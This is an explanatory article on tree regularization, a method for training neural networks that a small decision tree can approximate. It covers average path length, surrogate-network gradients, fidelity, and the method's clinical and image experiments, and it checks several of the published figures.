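# Tree regularization: training neural networks that small decision trees can approximate

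## What is tree regularization and why was it proposed?

Tree regularization trains a neural network so that a small decision tree can reproduce most of its predictions. At intervals during training, the method measures the size of the tree needed to mimic the network, and it adds an estimate of that size to the loss that training tries to reduce. If two networks are equally accurate, training therefore favors the one that a tree can mimic with fewer yes-or-no questions. Wu, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2017) presented the idea in *Beyond Sparsity*, a workshop talk on clinical prediction, and most of the evidence about it still comes from their research group.

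The motive was largely medical. Neural networks can predict outcomes from patient records, but no doctor can follow the arithmetic. In *Beyond Sparsity*, the full conference paper that followed in 2018, Wu, Hughes and colleagues list what clinicians could do with a model they could work through by hand: change an input slightly to see how the output changes, check each step against their own knowledge, and notice when a prediction rests on a bias in the data rather than a real cause.

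*Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization* (Nandi, Manning and Murty, 2025) uses the same name for an unrelated method, a penalty that pushes a language model's internal states towards the syntax trees of sentences.

### Networks, losses and penalties

A classifier network takes a list of numbers, called features, that describe a case and returns a probability for each label. In one of the group's medical tasks, the features are 35 vital signs and laboratory results, recorded hourly for patients with sepsis, and one of the labels is whether the patient died in hospital. The network has layers of units between its input and output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights.

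A cut-off, often 0.5, turns the network's predicted probability into a yes or a no. The decision boundary separates the inputs that get a yes from those that get a no. With two features, it is a curve that can be drawn on paper, which is impossible with 35. Because the share of correct answers depends on the cut-off, researchers often report the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, instead. The AUC equals the chance that the network scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

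The loss is a number that grows as the network's probabilities move away from the true labels. Regularization adds a penalty to it, and training then minimizes the sum:

Σₙ loss(yₙ, ŷₙ) + λΨ(W)

Here yₙ is the true label of example n, ŷₙ is the network's prediction, W is the full list of weights and Ψ(W) is the penalty. The regularization strength λ sets how much the penalty counts. At λ = 0 the penalty has no effect, and at a very high λ training shrinks the penalty even if the predictions become less accurate.

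The two standard choices for Ψ depend only on the weights. The L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values, and it tends to drive many of them to exactly zero, which leaves a sparse network. The L2 penalty measures their overall size and keeps them small without removing them. Both smooth or simplify the decision boundary, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this sometimes makes a network easier to interpret, but nothing guarantees it. Even a sparse network can be hard to follow, which is the reason for the phrase "beyond sparsity". For example, a network with 35 inputs, two layers of 30 units and one output has 1,980 weights. If an L1 penalty removed nine tenths of them, a reader would still have to follow 198 multiplications for every prediction.

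### Decision trees and simulability

A decision tree classifies an input by applying a sequence of tests. *Decision Trees*, a guide to scikit-learn, the Python library that Wu's group used to fit its trees, has an example that tells three kinds of iris apart. If the petal is at most 0.80 cm wide, the flower belongs to the first kind. If not, a second test at 1.75 cm separates the second kind from the third. The end points, where the tree gives its answer, are called leaves.

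Each test in a decision tree compares one feature with one threshold. On a plot of two features, each test corresponds to a horizontal or vertical line, so the tree's decision boundary is made of axis-aligned steps. A tree needs very few tests to represent a boundary that already runs along the axes, but it has to approximate a slanted or curved boundary with a staircase, and a closer approximation takes more tests.

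Finding the best possible tree is an NP-complete problem under several definitions of "best", so practical algorithms use a greedy search instead. The standard one, CART (Classification and Regression Trees), starts with all the examples in one group, tries the available features and thresholds, and keeps the split that leaves the two resulting groups purest. It then repeats the search inside each group. A common measure of impurity is the Gini index, the chance that two random draws from a group have different labels. A group of ten examples, five with each label, has a Gini index of 0.5. If a split puts four examples of one label on the left and the other six on the right, the left group is pure and the right group is divided one to five. The average impurity, weighted by group size, falls to about 0.17. CART never revises a split once it is made, and small changes in the data can produce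 a completely different tree.

If nothing limits the tree's size, CART also keeps splitting until it fits the noise in the data. One way to limit it is to set a minimum leaf size (h), which rules out leaves with fewer than h examples. Another is pruning, which removes branches after the tree has grown. Cost-complexity pruning, for instance, adds a fixed penalty for each leaf and removes branches that reduce the error by less than the penalty for their extra leaves.

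Wu's group wanted trees to provide simulability, which *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) defines. A model is simulable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". Lipton does not consider every tree simulable, and notes that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact network. He also separates the total size of a model from the work that one prediction takes. A full ten-level tree has 1,023 tests, but each input passes through only ten of them. Tree regularization penalizes the work per prediction, measured as the average path length (APL), the mean number of tests an input passes through to reach a leaf.

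### Fitting a tree to a finished network

The idea of copying a network with a tree is much older than tree regularization. In 1996, Craven and Shavlik described an algorithm called TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN treats the trained network as a black box and grows a tree using the network's outputs as labels, instead of the labels in the data set. When too few training examples reach the lower branches, it generates new inputs and uses the network to label those too.

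Craven and Shavlik measured how well a tree made in this way copies the network by its fidelity, which is the share of test inputs on which the tree and the network give the same answer. Suppose both classify ten patients and each gets eight right. The network is wrong about patients 4 and 9, and the tree is wrong about patients 4 and 8. They disagree only on patients 8 and 9, so fidelity is 8 out of 10. Patient 4 counts as a match because both make the same mistake. Equal accuracy therefore does not imply perfect fidelity. High fidelity can also be easy to achieve. If a network predicts "no" for 95 patients in 100, a tree with no tests that always predicts "no" has a fidelity of 0.95.

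Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets. For comparison they ran C4.5, a close relative of CART, on the true labels.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Mean number of tests in TREPAN's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
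| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

These respectable results are evidence that extraction after training can work, but they came from easy conditions. The networks had a single hidden layer of at most 40 units. TREPAN's tests were also richer than CART's, since one test could check whether at least two of three conditions hold. Craven and Shavlik capped the trees at 15 tests because some networks need very large trees to describe them faithfully. With this cap, the promoter tree gave a different answer from its network on about one input in seven. Lifting the cap may improve agreement, but it would make the tree harder to read.

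Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, trace this dilemma to how networks are trained. Ordinary training rewards only correct predictions, so the decision boundary can bend wherever that lowers the loss, and the tree needs more tests to follow each bend away from the axes. Distilling such a network into a simple form afterwards is, they write, "a somewhat ill-posed problem", because a simple form that matches the network may not exist.

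### The argument from many solutions

The case for changing the training itself starts from the observation that training a neural network can end at many different settings of the weights that predict about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) had drawn attention to the same thing in statistical models of all kinds, calling it Rashomon, "the multiplicity of good models".

When several solutions have the same plain loss, chance and the details of the training procedure determine which one training reaches. These solutions may differ in how large a decision tree is needed to mimic them. For example, Wu and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, on a synthetic task. The tree fitted to the network's predictions had nine tests with a weak tree penalty (λ = 1) and three with a strong one (λ = 1,000). If some of the accurate solutions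 are easy to mimic, a penalty on tree size steers training toward one of them, in the best case without reducing accuracy.

The argument depends on that "if", because a problem can have many good solutions without any of them resembling a small tree. In the synthetic task, the researchers generated the labels with a short rule, so a tree-like solution existed by design. Real data may not have one, and it is easy to construct data that don't. If the true label depends on whether one feature exceeds another, every accurate network has a slanted boundary, which a faithful tree must approximate with a staircase of splits.

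Parity, the function that is true when an odd number of its inputs are on, is the extreme case. Changing any one input changes the output, so an exact tree has to test every input on every path. With eight inputs, the tree has 256 leaves for every network that computes parity correctly, so a penalty can shorten the tree only by making the network wrong.

Wu and colleagues concede in the 2021 article that they had implicitly assumed an accurate and simulable solution exists. Whether this assumption holds for a given data set has to be tested by experiment. They write that in many domains there may be no such solution, because accuracy depends on complexity, so they give each region of the input space its own tree.

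The argument also applies only to the network's outputs. A tree that produces the same outputs as a network may compute them differently, and the penalty doesn't remove any of the network's weights.

### How the method developed

Researchers had prepared networks for rule extraction before tree regularization. In the 1990s Rudy Setiono trained shallow networks with a penalty on large weights and pruned their connections before extracting rules from them. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, applied the approach to deeper networks. They started with networks of three hidden layers that reproduced twenty logical functions perfectly, including parity. Then they removed connections one at a time, retrained after each removal, and kept the removal if accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original.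 In some runs they first added a penalty that pushed every hidden unit towards the extremes of its range, so that "on" or "off" would describe its state well.

The rules extracted from the pruned networks were much more compact, with no substantial loss of accuracy as long as the extraction algorithm could set its own thresholds for the hidden units. When the algorithm was given only a quarter of the possible inputs, the rules from pruned networks beat C4.5 on 16 of 20 functions. On parity, no extracted rule set did better than guessing on unseen inputs.

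González and colleagues had the same aim as tree regularization but used a different method. They extract rules from the hidden units layer by layer, and they retrain the network toward sparse weights and extreme activations in the hope that this will make the rules simpler. Tree regularization fits a tree without using the network's internals, as TREPAN did, and includes the size of that tree directly in the loss.

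The workshop talk on tree regularization, also from 2017, covered two clinical tasks. The 2018 paper, presented at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), added a speech task. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at the 2020 AAAI conference, then used one tree per region. The 2021 article in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research combined the two versions and extended the experiments to standard image data sets. Wu, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez co-wrote all four publications. Their networks are small by current standards. In the 2018 paper, Wu and colleagues describe scaling the method to recurrent networks with hundreds of units, which they consider enough for many problems in healthcare.

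## How is the size of the approximating tree measured?

Tree regularization replaces the general penalty Ψ(W) with the average path length (APL) of a decision tree that imitates the network's current predictions. The network in training is the target network, and the tree is its distilled tree. Wu and colleagues calculate the APL in four steps:

1. Run the target network on a reference data set, a fixed collection of N inputs from the training data, and use a cut-off to turn each predicted probability into a yes or a no.
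2. Fit a CART tree to these answers, with at least h examples in every leaf.
3. Prune the tree by removing any branch that makes no difference to its performance on examples held back from the fitting.
4. Count the tests that each reference input passes through, and take the mean.

As a formula, with T for the pruned tree and xₙ for reference input n:

Ω(W) = (1/N) Σₙ PathLength(T, xₙ)

The count doesn't include the leaf, so a tree with no tests has an APL of 0. The calculation doesn't use the true labels, which affect training only through the prediction loss. A small change in the weights can abruptly change the tree's shape, so training uses an estimate of Ω(W) from a second network, called the surrogate network. The group uses the exact calculation to compare finished networks, including those trained with L1 and L2 penalties.

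### Choices inside the calculation

The cut-off in the first step discards much of the information in the network's output. Predicted risks of 0.51 and 0.99 both become a yes. If an outcome is rare, a network may give every patient a risk below 0.5. Every prediction then becomes a no, so the APL is 0, even if the network ranks patients well enough to have a high AUC.

Each time step in a sequence counts as one example. The published trees for recurrent networks test only the values at the current step, whereas the networks also use information from earlier steps. If a prediction depends on that history, the tree can match it only to the extent that the current values reflect it. For networks that predict several outcomes at once, the group's later sepsis experiments use one tree per outcome and add up the APLs.

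Pruning is necessary because different trees can represent the same answers. A branch whose leaves all agree lengthens the path without changing any prediction. One of the HIV trees that Wu and colleagues published in 2021 still has such a branch. When the viral load is at most 12,874.5, two further tests lead to four leaves with the same majority answer. Such variation makes the APL harder for the surrogate network to estimate. For the same reason, the group fixes the random seed of the tree-fitting program, which can otherwise return different trees for the same predictions.

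The minimum leaf size h determines how much detail the tree can follow. The group set it to 1,000 for the medical and speech tasks, and to 100 or 25 for smaller tabular data sets. For image classifiers, it always measured the APL with h = 1. An APL of 5 therefore does not represent the same complexity in every experiment.

A published tree for patients with sepsis shows the effect of h = 1,000. It imitates a network's predictions about the maximum dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, over 100,852 hourly records. The first test, on the acid-base balance of the blood, sends 91,234 records directly to a leaf, which keeps the APL down to 1.17. A blood pressure test sends another 4,706 to a leaf, and a coma score test sends 2,143. A fourth test, on white blood cells, divides the remaining 2,769 into leaves of 1,330 and 1,439 records. The network's predictions are mixed in both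 leaves, but CART cannot divide either one again because each new leaf would need at least 1,000 records.

The tree disagrees with the network on exactly 1,000 of these records, or about 1%. But the network gives the rarer of its two answers only 1,609 times, and the tree gives the other answer in 585 of those cases. The overall rate of disagreement is low because most records are easy, and nearly all the disagreement falls on the few hard ones.

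### The signal-and-noise tree

The group's synthetic task, for which a short rule generates the labels, is simple enough to work through completely. It has 100 sequences of 50 steps, which makes 5,000 points, and each point has 14 features that are either on or off. With a strong tree penalty (λ = 1,000), the distilled tree gives a yes only if feature 0 is on, feature 3 is on and feature 4 is off. Feature 0 is off for 2,546 points, which leave the tree after one test. Another 1,744 leave after the second test, and the last 710 need all three. The total is

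2,546 × 1 + 1,744 × 2 + 710 × 3 = 8,164 tests,

and dividing by 5,000 gives an APL of about 1.63.

In the nine-test tree from the weak penalty (λ = 1), the same 2,546 points leave after the first test, but 770 points, about one in seven, pass through eight tests. The points take 14,778 tests in total, for an APL of about 2.96. The tree from the strong penalty has two thirds fewer tests, but its average path is only 45% shorter. The nine-test tree also shows that a tree can have an APL below 3 and still have long paths.

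The published figures for the same task have a problem. Testing an on-off feature twice on the same path cannot separate anything further, so no path on these data can have more than 14 tests. Yet Wu and colleagues report APLs above 25 for networks with L1 and L2 penalties. Unless those trees had inputs beyond the 14 features, these numbers cannot be average path lengths as defined in the algorithm. They may be node counts, since the article elsewhere describes a plot of APL in terms of "small node count". The order of the methods on such a plot may still be right, but readers should not take the values for this task as numbers of steps.

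### Why "simple" depends on the features

The following calculation, which is not from the group's papers, shows how much the APL depends on the angle between the decision boundary and the axes. Suppose a network takes two features, x₁ and x₂, and the inputs are spread evenly over the unit square. If the network outputs yes whenever x₂ is above 0.5, the tree needs one test and makes no errors.

Now suppose the answer is yes whenever x₂ is greater than x₁, so that the boundary is the diagonal. A tree can approximate it by cutting the square into k columns of equal width and using one threshold for x₂ in each column. When k is a power of 2, finding the right column takes log₂(k) tests, and the threshold adds one more. In each column, the flat threshold misclassifies two triangles with a combined area of 1/(4k²), so the error over all k columns is 1/(4k). With eight columns, the tree is wrong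 on about 3% of the square and has an APL of 4. Doubling the number of columns halves the error and adds one test to every path.

A tree can achieve a lower APL than the column tree by halving the square along x₁ and then along x₂, which gives four smaller squares. The diagonal misses two of them, and these become leaves. The other two are small copies of the original problem, so the tree splits them the same way, ending with a single threshold in each of the smallest squares. Each round sends half of the remaining inputs to leaves, so the APL stays below 4 no matter how closely the tree follows the diagonal.

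| Error | APL, column tree | Tests in column tree | APL, halving tree | Tests in halving tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3.1% | 4 | 15 | 3.6 | 29 |
| 0.8% | 6 | 63 | 3.9 | 125 |
| 0.2% | 8 | 255 | 4.0 | 509 |

CART's greedy search would not find either tree exactly, but the table shows that a tree approximating a slanted boundary needs many tests in total and can still have a low APL. If the data included the difference x₂ − x₁ as a feature, one test would reproduce the diagonal perfectly.

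Wu and colleagues made a choice of this kind for images. Their networks received raw pixels, but a person cannot follow a tree that tests single pixels, so they divided each image into boxes of several sizes and fitted the tree to the average brightness of each box. The APL then measures how simple the network is in terms of these boxes, and the same network would have a different APL with other features. They list this dependence among the method's limitations, because a short tree does not help a reader to whom its features mean nothing.

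### What the penalty leaves out

The APL does not measure how often the distilled tree agrees with the target network. Two networks whose trees have the same APL receive the same penalty, even if one tree has a fidelity of 99% and the other 80%. Wu and colleagues write that they fix the tree's "accuracy parameter" so that the tree has to model the network well. But the only such setting in their algorithm is h, which limits the size of a leaf, not the number of disagreements inside it.

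A large h can therefore give a complicated network a very small tree. Suppose h is 1,000 and the network outputs yes for 499 of 100,000 reference inputs, in some intricate pattern. Every leaf must hold at least 1,000 inputs, so noes are the majority in every leaf and every leaf predicts no. Pruning then removes all the tests. The APL is 0 and fidelity is 99.5%, but the tree doesn't show when the network outputs yes.

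A network that gives the same answer to every input also has an APL of 0, the lowest possible value. Only the prediction loss discourages this solution, so training can end there if λ is too high. In the image experiments, L1 and L2 penalties beyond a certain strength caused the same collapse, reducing APL to 0.0 and accuracy to chance. A low APL is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the network's accuracy and the tree's fidelity.

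Wu and colleagues accept the lack of a fidelity term in the penalty because they regard perfect fidelity as in some sense undesirable. It would mean that the network had learned exactly the boundary of a tree. They want the network to depart from the tree on cases that a small tree handles badly, and they measure fidelity after training. This is a reasonable aim, but the penalty does not control how many cases the network departs from the tree on, or which ones.

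### Path length or number of tests

An obvious alternative to the APL is the total number of nodes in the tree. Wu and colleagues argued against it in 2018 because it might penalize accurate trees that have short paths for most inputs and more complex logic for a few outliers. Their argument is based on Lipton's distinction between the size of a model and the work needed to make one prediction.

The 2021 article tested a version of the penalty that instead used the number of nodes in the distilled tree, again estimated by a surrogate network. Wu and colleagues trained six-layer networks on four public data sets about bank marketing, gamma-ray detection, income and wine quality. They compared the results by APL and by F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases that a network finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

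Networks with the node-count penalty did worse than those with an APL penalty, whether the APL came from one tree for all inputs or a separate tree for each region. As λ increased, the node-count networks jumped from long paths and good F1 scores to short paths and poor scores, with little in between. Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. A tree with few nodes is less expressive than a tree with short paths, so penalizing the node count tends to produce trivial trees. The node count also varies more during training, which makes it harder for the surrogate network to predict.

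This is useful evidence about training, but it does not settle which measure is better. The comparison ranks networks by APL, which the node-count penalty was not designed to reduce. The second explanation concerns the surrogate network and might not apply to a better estimator. The penalty on the APL of a single tree also had a similar weakness on these data sets, because F1 scores fell quickly as λ increased.

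The right measure also depends on the reader's purpose. A doctor checking one prediction has to follow one path, but someone approving the model before a hospital uses it needs to read the whole tree, so the number of tests matters more to them. The halving tree with 509 tests has an APL just under 4, half that of the column tree, but it would take twice as long to read in full.

### Path length and human effort

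Wu and colleagues have given two different limits for the size of tree a person can simulate. In 2018, they described trees with path lengths of up to 25 as small enough to work through by hand. In 2021, they wrote that a tree with an APL of up to 10 may be simulable, and that one beyond 20 would be "extremely costly, if not impossible" for a person to understand. Some trees within the 2018 limit would therefore be too large by the 2021 standard. On the speech task, the penalty reduced the APL from 60 to 30 before the network lost too much accuracy, and they acknowledge in the 2021 article that a tree with an APL of 30 is not interpretable.

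Neither limit comes from an experiment with readers. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) uses a stricter limit, citing a suggestion from 2000 that people can understand explanations of at most about five to nine elements.

A controlled study supports the basic assumption that longer paths are harder to follow. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online and asked each to work out the answers of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network. They kept the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried. The researchers counted the operations a computer performs to reach each answer. For a decision tree, this count grows almost in proportion to the number of tests. In their example, a path of 5 tests takes 17 operations and a path of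 10 takes 32. As the count rose, participants took longer, and on the trees they also made more mistakes.

Even small trees were also hard for some participants in the study. Of the 930 participants, 717 (77%) got the tree's answer right, compared with 556 (60%) for the neural network. Half of the correct answers were yes and half were no, so a participant who guessed had an even chance of being right. If everyone who could not follow the tree guessed, only about 54% followed it. The participants were members of the public working with meaningless features, and clinicians who know what the features stand for might do better.

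Effort also depends on more than length. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), participants answered questions about written rules of varying complexity. Introducing a new concept could add about 20 seconds to the response time, while making the rules longer added about 10. The effect of new concepts was statistically significant in both settings, while the effect of the number of lines was significant in only one. The APL doesn't distinguish between familiar and unfamiliar concepts, so a test of a patient's age counts the same as a test of arterial base excess.

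Doshi-Velez's own group found that the best measure varies with the data. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) trained 500 decision trees on each of several data sets and kept only those above a set accuracy. They then searched for the trees whose answers people could work out fastest, using only the response times of machine learning researchers. On data about edible and poisonous mushrooms, they arrived at trees with the shortest paths and the fewest nodes, but on census data they arrived at trees that used the fewest features.

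Lage and colleagues conclude that measures such as path length are a good starting point but "not the full story", and cite a case in which doctors preferred longer trees to shorter ones. Their own trees had at most seven levels, so their experiment provides no basis for choosing between limits of 10 and 25 tests.

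## How can gradient descent lower a penalty that has no usable gradient?

Gradient descent calculates, for each weight in a network, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. These rates of change form the gradient, and training moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This works for the prediction loss, which varies smoothly with the weights. But the average path length (APL) of the distilled tree changes only in jumps, so training uses the gradient of the surrogate network's estimate of the APL instead.

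### Why the APL has no useful slope

A classifier with one feature and one adjustable number, b, shows the difficulty. It outputs yes when the feature is above b, and the four reference inputs have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. At b = 2.3 the answers are no, no, yes, yes. A decision tree can reproduce them with one test, so the APL is 1. Moving b to 2.9 changes no answers. Moving it to 3.5 changes the third answer to no, but one test is still enough. Once b reaches 4, every answer is no, so the tree needs no tests and the APL drops to 0. The slope of the APL is therefore zero everywhere except at b = 1 and b = 4, where the APL jumps and has no slope.

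A network with thousands of weights behaves the same way. The weights affect the tree only through the network's yes-or-no answers. N inputs allow at most 2ᴺ patterns of answers, so the APL can take only a finite number of values, and it stays constant as long as the network's output for each input stays on the same side of the cut-off. A single changed answer can change CART's first split and so produce a different tree. Increasing the regularization strength λ does not help, because it only multiplies a slope of zero.

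### The surrogate network

The surrogate network takes the target network's full list of weights, W, as its input and returns one number, Ω̂(W). Wu and colleagues fit it to J pairs, each consisting of a weight vector Wⱼ and the true APL of the network with those weights, Ω(Wⱼ). They choose the surrogate's own parameters, ξ, to minimize

Σⱼ (Ω(Wⱼ) − Ω̂(Wⱼ; ξ))² + ε‖ξ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the estimates. The second is a mild L2 penalty on the surrogate itself. The target network then trains on

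Σₙ loss(yₙ, ŷₙ) + λΩ̂(W)

and both terms now have a gradient.

For the parabola, medical and speech tasks, the surrogate has one hidden layer of 25 units. In outline, it computes

Ω̂(W) = a₀ + Σₖ aₖ s(vₖ·W + cₖ), with k running from 1 to 25,

where s is a smooth nonlinear function and each vₖ has one entry for every weight in the target network. By the chain rule, the gradient is

Σₖ aₖ s′(vₖ·W + cₖ) vₖ

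The penalty can therefore push the target network only along combinations of the same 25 vectors until the surrogate is refit.

The full procedure from the 2018 paper and its appendix runs as follows:

1. Train several copies of the target network without the penalty, each from different random starting weights, and save their weights along the way. Draw some further weight vectors at random.
2. Fit and prune a tree for each saved or random weight vector, record its true APL, and fit the surrogate to these pairs.
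3. Start the penalized training. For each batch of examples, compute the prediction loss, feed the current weights to the surrogate, add λ times its estimate, and take one gradient step on the target network's weights.
4. Compute the true APL at the new weights and store the pair.
5. After a fixed number of steps, discard the old pairs, add new artificial ones and refit the surrogate.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until training ends, then fit the final distilled tree.

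This loop uses the true APL only as a training label for the surrogate, so gradient descent updates the target network with the surrogate's gradient even when the surrogate's estimate is wrong.

### Keeping the estimate accurate

Each training step yields only one new pair, so the surrogate would have almost nothing to fit at the start of the penalized run. Steps 1 and 2 supply pairs in advance, using unpenalized restarts and random weight vectors.

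Later in training, the early pairs go out of date. As the target network moves away from its starting weights, it stops resembling the networks those pairs describe. A high learning rate makes this happen sooner. Wu and colleagues therefore keep only the pairs from a recent window, whose length they choose by trial. This also makes each fit faster.

The fitted surrogate goes out of date too, so the group refits it every 25 steps for the medical and speech tasks, every 50 for the signal-and-noise task and the public tabular data sets, and every 100 for a simple task with two features. For the image classifiers, the group refits it every epoch, which is a full pass through the training data. A larger surrogate, with 100 hidden units instead of 25, predicted the APL extremely well for a few iterations and then quickly became inaccurate, a sign of overfitting.

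These measures were not always enough. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019), a version of the paper that introduced one tree per region, acknowledges that even the single surrogate was very sensitive to its settings and that repeated runs found different solutions. The regional penalty made the problem worse because it needs a surrogate for every region. Wu and colleagues describe three remedies in the 2021 article.

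The first improvement is a better source of artificial pairs. Restarts and random weights had, in their words, "introduced more noise than signal". They now mix recent weight vectors instead, for example 50% of one, 30% of another and 20% of a third. They draw the proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random non-negative numbers that add up to 1. For every mixture they fit a tree and compute the true APL, so only the weights are artificial.

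The second remedy is to prune branches that change no prediction. The 2018 appendix already included pruning, but its rule removed a branch only if doing so lowered the error on held-out examples. Removing a redundant branch leaves the error unchanged, so that rule would have kept it. The 2021 article describes a rule that removes any such branch.

The third is the fixed random seed. Wu and colleagues explain that many tree-fitting programs save time by considering a random sample of the features, which makes the label vary in ways that no surrogate can predict from the weights. Fixing the seed makes the label repeatable, although another seed might have given a shorter or longer tree.

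Wu and colleagues measured the effect of two of these choices on the squared error of the surrogates over 500 epochs:

| Condition | Mean squared error | Largest squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Without artificial pairs | 0.069 | 0.987 |
| With artificial pairs | 0.015 | 0.298 |
| Randomized tree fitting | 0.116 | 1.731 |
| Deterministic tree fitting | 0.024 | 0.371 |

Each choice reduced the mean error by a factor of nearly five. If the APLs were not rescaled, the square roots of the mean errors give a typical error of about 0.26 tests without artificial pairs and 0.12 tests with them. The largest error with randomized trees corresponds to 1.3 tests, which is substantial when the aim is an APL below 5.

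These figures describe the surrogate's estimate of the APL, but training uses the slope of that estimate. A surrogate that always returned the average APL of the last 50 steps would have a small error whenever the APL changed slowly, but its slope would be zero, so the penalty would have no effect on training. Wu and colleagues do not report how well the surrogate predicts whether a change in the weights will raise or lower the true APL.

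There is indirect evidence that the surrogate's slope is useful. The 2018 appendix lists the true APL of finished networks at increasing values of λ. On the speech task, the APL falls at each of twelve increases, from 66.3 at λ = 0.01 to 9.0 at λ = 7,000. The sum of the APLs for the sepsis outcomes falls from 91.8 to 13.4 over ten values of λ, and the sum for the HIV outcomes falls from 91.0 to 7.4 over nine, again without a rise. A surrogate with a random slope would be unlikely to produce such steady declines. The results at the largest values of λ are weaker evidence, because some of those networks had almost stopped distinguishing between cases, which lowers the APL by itself.

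### Training time

The 2018 appendix gives the time for one epoch on a single Intel Core i5 processor, including the time to train the surrogate. The networks were small, with 10 recurrent units. The hybrid model combines 5 such units with a hidden Markov model, a simpler sequence model that moves between a few discrete states.

| Task | Markov model alone | Recurrent network | Recurrent network, tree penalty | Hybrid | Hybrid, tree penalty |
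|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal and noise | 17 s | 30 s | 44 s | 50 s | 73 s |
| Sepsis | 590 s | 822 s | 2,015 s | 1,667 s | 2,444 s |
| Speech (TIMIT) | 1,669 s | 2,117 s | 3,977 s | 3,207 s | 4,601 s |

Wu and colleagues say tree regularization takes less than twice as long as an L2 penalty, citing the speech task, where the ratio is 1.9. For the recurrent network on the sepsis data, however, the ratio is about 2.5. The times also varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 812 seconds for the speech figure of 3,977 seconds.

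They add that they refit the surrogate only once every 25 epochs, which lowers the average time per epoch on the speech task to 2,191 seconds. This figure assumes that one epoch in 25 takes 3,977 seconds and the other 24 take no longer than with L2. But the paper's table of settings gives a refitting frequency of 25, and the 2021 article specifies 25 steps. With 3,697 training sequences in batches of 256, an epoch on the speech task has about 15 steps, so 25 steps are less than two epochs. If the 3,977 seconds include one refit, the average would then be about 3,200 seconds. The 2021 article's discussion of limitations instead describes refitting at every epoch, which would save no time.

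Fitting the trees may take longer than fitting the surrogate. Wu and colleagues report 15.3 microseconds for a tree on 1,000 examples with 10 features. This is implausibly fast, since sorting ten columns of 1,000 numbers takes roughly 100,000 comparisons, and the intended unit was probably milliseconds. They say the time grows in proportion to F × N × log N for N examples with F features. If the unit was milliseconds, one tree on the 100,852 sepsis records, with 35 features, would take about 590 times as long, or 9 seconds. With five outcomes and 28 batches per epoch, tree fitting would take about 1,260 seconds, which is close to the 1,193 seconds that the penalty added, although the match may be luck. If trees account for most of the added time, refitting the surrogate less often saves little time unless the researchers also compute the true APL less often.

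The 2021 article reports new timings for sepsis, averaged over 100 trials. They are far shorter than the earlier ones, but the two sets are hard to compare because the set-up is different. A refit here means generating 1,000 mixtures, computing their APLs and training the surrogate for 100 epochs. The last two columns below are calculated from the published times.

| Penalty | One epoch | One refit | Average with a refit every epoch | Average with a refit every 25 epochs |
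|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 2.4 s | none | 2.4 s | 2.4 s |
| Global tree | 5.9 s | 21.4 s | 27.3 s | 6.8 s |
| Regional trees, five surrogates | 6.6 s | 39.9 s | 46.5 s | 8.2 s |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the regional penalty does not require much computation. That is fair for networks of this size, which train in minutes or hours either way. But in these trials, training took 3 to 11 times as long with the global penalty as with L2, depending on how often the surrogate needed refitting, and 3 to 19 times as long with the regional penalty. Wu and colleagues suggest refitting only some of the surrogates when there are many regions.

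### How the surrogate scales

The group's simplest task has 500 points in a square, with the label yes above a parabola and no below it, apart from some labels near the curve that the researchers flipped. The target network has two inputs, hidden layers of 100, 100 and 10 units, and one output. Counting the constant that each unit adds to its sum, it has

300 + 10,100 + 1,010 + 11 = 11,421 weights.

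The surrogate's 25 hidden units each need a connection to all of them, so the surrogate has 285,576 parameters. Wu and colleagues typically use 50 pairs for synthetic tasks and 100 for real data, plus the artificial pairs. The same arithmetic for the largest networks in the 2018 appendix, with 25 hidden units in each surrogate, gives:

| Target network | Weights in target network | Parameters in surrogate | Pairs before augmentation |
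|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola | 11,421 | 286,000 | about 50 |
| Speech, 75 recurrent units | 23,100 | 578,000 | 100 |
| Sepsis, 100 recurrent units | 41,400 | 1.04 million | 100 |
| HIV, 100 recurrent units | 54,700 | 1.37 million | 100 |

The image classifiers in the 2021 article have about 149,000 weights each, and the first layer of their surrogate has 128 units, so that layer alone has 19 million parameters. The surrogate has fewer units than the target network but, in these examples, at least 25 times as many parameters, although Wu and colleagues expect it in general to be "a much smaller model than the target neural model". Evaluating the surrogate still takes little compute, because each training step requires one pass through it and a batch of passes through the target network.

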